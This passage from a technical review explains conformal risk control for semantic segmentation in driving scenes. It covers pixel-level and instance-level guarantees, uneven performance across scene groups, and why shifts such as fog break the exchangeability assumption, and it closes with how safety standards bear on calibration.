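B is the largest possible loss for one image, usually 1. If a pixel has probabilities of 0.93 for road, 0.06 for sidewalk and 0.01 for person, its set contains road and sidewalk at λ = 0.95, and also person at λ = 0.995. A planner could brake whenever the set for a pixel in the vehicle's path includes person.

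The method guarantees that the expected loss on a new image is at most α, provided the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The extra term B/(n + 1) allows for the limited size of the calibration set. With 400 images and α = 1%, the average loss on those images must be no more than 0.75%. For α = 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 images, even if none of them has any loss. The 500 Cityscapes validation images therefore can't support a useful guarantee at that level, however good the network is.

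Mossina and colleagues tested an older network, PSPNet, on Cityscapes. Here the loss is the share of an image's pixels whose true label is missing from the set:

| Accepted loss | Observed loss | Average labels per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.23 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.00 |

With a limit of 5%, the ordinary mask was already good enough. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, a limit of 1% required an average of 15 labels per pixel, too many to be of much use to a planner.

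The loss is an average over pixels, so even a loss of 1% allows the sets to omit the true label for about 20,000 pixels in a Cityscapes image. The person at 50 metres from the earlier example covers no more than half that many pixels, so the guarantee could hold even if the sets left out a pedestrian in every image.

A stricter loss counts the whole image as a failure if even one pixel's set omits the true label. Under this loss, the method put nearly every class into nearly every set. It gave 2.56 labels per pixel when an image failed only if more than 1% of its pixels lacked the true label, and 1% of images were allowed to fail. (With 10% of images allowed to fail, the table lists smaller sets when 99% of pixels must be covered than when 95% must be, which can't be right, so the two rows are probably swapped.) Mossina and colleagues suggest a separate guarantee for priority classes such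 as pedestrians, but leave that and guarantees for video to future work.

Conformal prediction still needs good probabilities. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) points out that overconfident scores confine the useful values of λ to a narrow range, so a tiny change in λ can greatly alter the mask. Spreading the scores out made the prediction sets more stable and tighter.

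*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) applies the guarantee to objects instead of pixels. For each query, the method returns several candidate masks, and the guarantee concerns the probability that at least one overlaps the true object well enough. Thousands of correct road pixels can no longer make up for a missed object. But the accuracy of the underlying networks limited how often the sets could include such a mask, and the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian for whom there was no query.

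### An average can hide the difficult scenes

Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, show how unevenly an average guarantee can work out. They divided Cityscapes images into three groups by how much of the image is road, because they expect images with little road to contain more important objects. They used 400 images for calibration and 100 for testing, repeated this over 1,000 random splits, and set the acceptable loss at 10%. These are the averages for three methods:

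| Method | Overall loss | Loss in the worst group | Area of label sets relative to the true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, ordinary average | 9.6% | 18.7% | 2.9 |
| One threshold, weighted average | 4.3% | 10.1% | 6.8 |
| A separate threshold per group | 8.9% | 10.2% | 50.8 |

The ordinary method met its target overall but missed it by nearly a factor of two in the worst group. Using a separate threshold for each group fixed this but produced enormous sets, because the smallest group had too few calibration images. The ratio of 50.8 is an average over classes, so small classes may account for much of it. The average number of labels per pixel was only about 2. A car using separate thresholds would also have to estimate which group an image belongs to, because the groups depend on the true mask, which the car doesn't have.

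Combes and colleagues' weighted method avoids this by using one threshold for all images. It multiplies an image's loss by the weight of its group divided by the group's frequency. If a group has a weight of 0.5 but makes up only 10% of the images, each of its losses counts five times. The method controls the weighted average loss but not the loss in each group, and it needs more data because of the weights. In their other experiment, on polyps in medical images, B was about 13. With 400 calibration images, the term B/(n + 1) alone takes up 3.2 of the available 10 percentage points.

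*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, also from 2026, takes a simpler approach. It keeps one label per pixel but rejects the label if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold for the predicted class. On street scenes filmed from a bicycle in Lisbon, with a target error of 1%, a DINOv2 network accepted 98% of the pixels it labelled as path, and 0.5% of those accepted were wrong. It accepted 67% of the pixels it labelled as obstacles, with a reported error of 37% among those accepted.

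The obstacle figure conflicts with another table in the same paper, which implies that only 16% of all pixels labelled as obstacles were wrong. Even if the network had rejected only correct pixels, the error among the accepted 67% couldn't have exceeded 24%. The study therefore doesn't establish how well the method controls errors on obstacles, although the paper's advice to check risk separately for each class is sound.

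### Why fog breaks the guarantee

Conformal guarantees require calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A mixture of clear images meets this requirement, which is violated when a system calibrated on clear images then drives into fog.

Suppose that on clear images the network gives the true class a probability below 0.01 at 1% of pixels. A threshold of 0.01 then excludes the true class from the label set at the intended 1% of pixels. If fog raises that share to 6%, the same threshold excludes the true class at 6% of pixels. The label sets may grow somewhat as the network becomes less certain, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they grow enough to keep the error rate at 1%. They may not grow at all where the network stays confident in its mistakes.

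Calibrating on foggy images restores the guarantee for fog of the same kind. A system could keep a separate threshold for each type of weather, but it would have to recognise the weather correctly and have enough labelled images of each type. This doesn't help with conditions nobody has recorded. A car can monitor the average size of its label sets or the overall uncertainty of an image and slow down when either is unusual, but this check will miss some unfamiliar conditions, and the guarantee doesn't cover those misses.

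### Standards and law

The two driving-safety standards cited in these studies don't settle which measure to use. Cheng and colleagues note that ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, has an appendix on the safety of neural networks, but its detailed example is 3D object detection rather than segmentation. Liu and colleagues took their four levels of crash severity from ISO 26262. Those levels could help set the cost of a collision in the braking rule, but they don't specify how accurate a stated probability must be.

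A manufacturer would also have to check the current texts of ISO 21448 (hazards that arise without a malfunction) and ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles), and the accuracy and robustness requirements in the EU AI Act. The studies discussed here don't show whether any of the three specifies a calibration measure or sets a limit for one.
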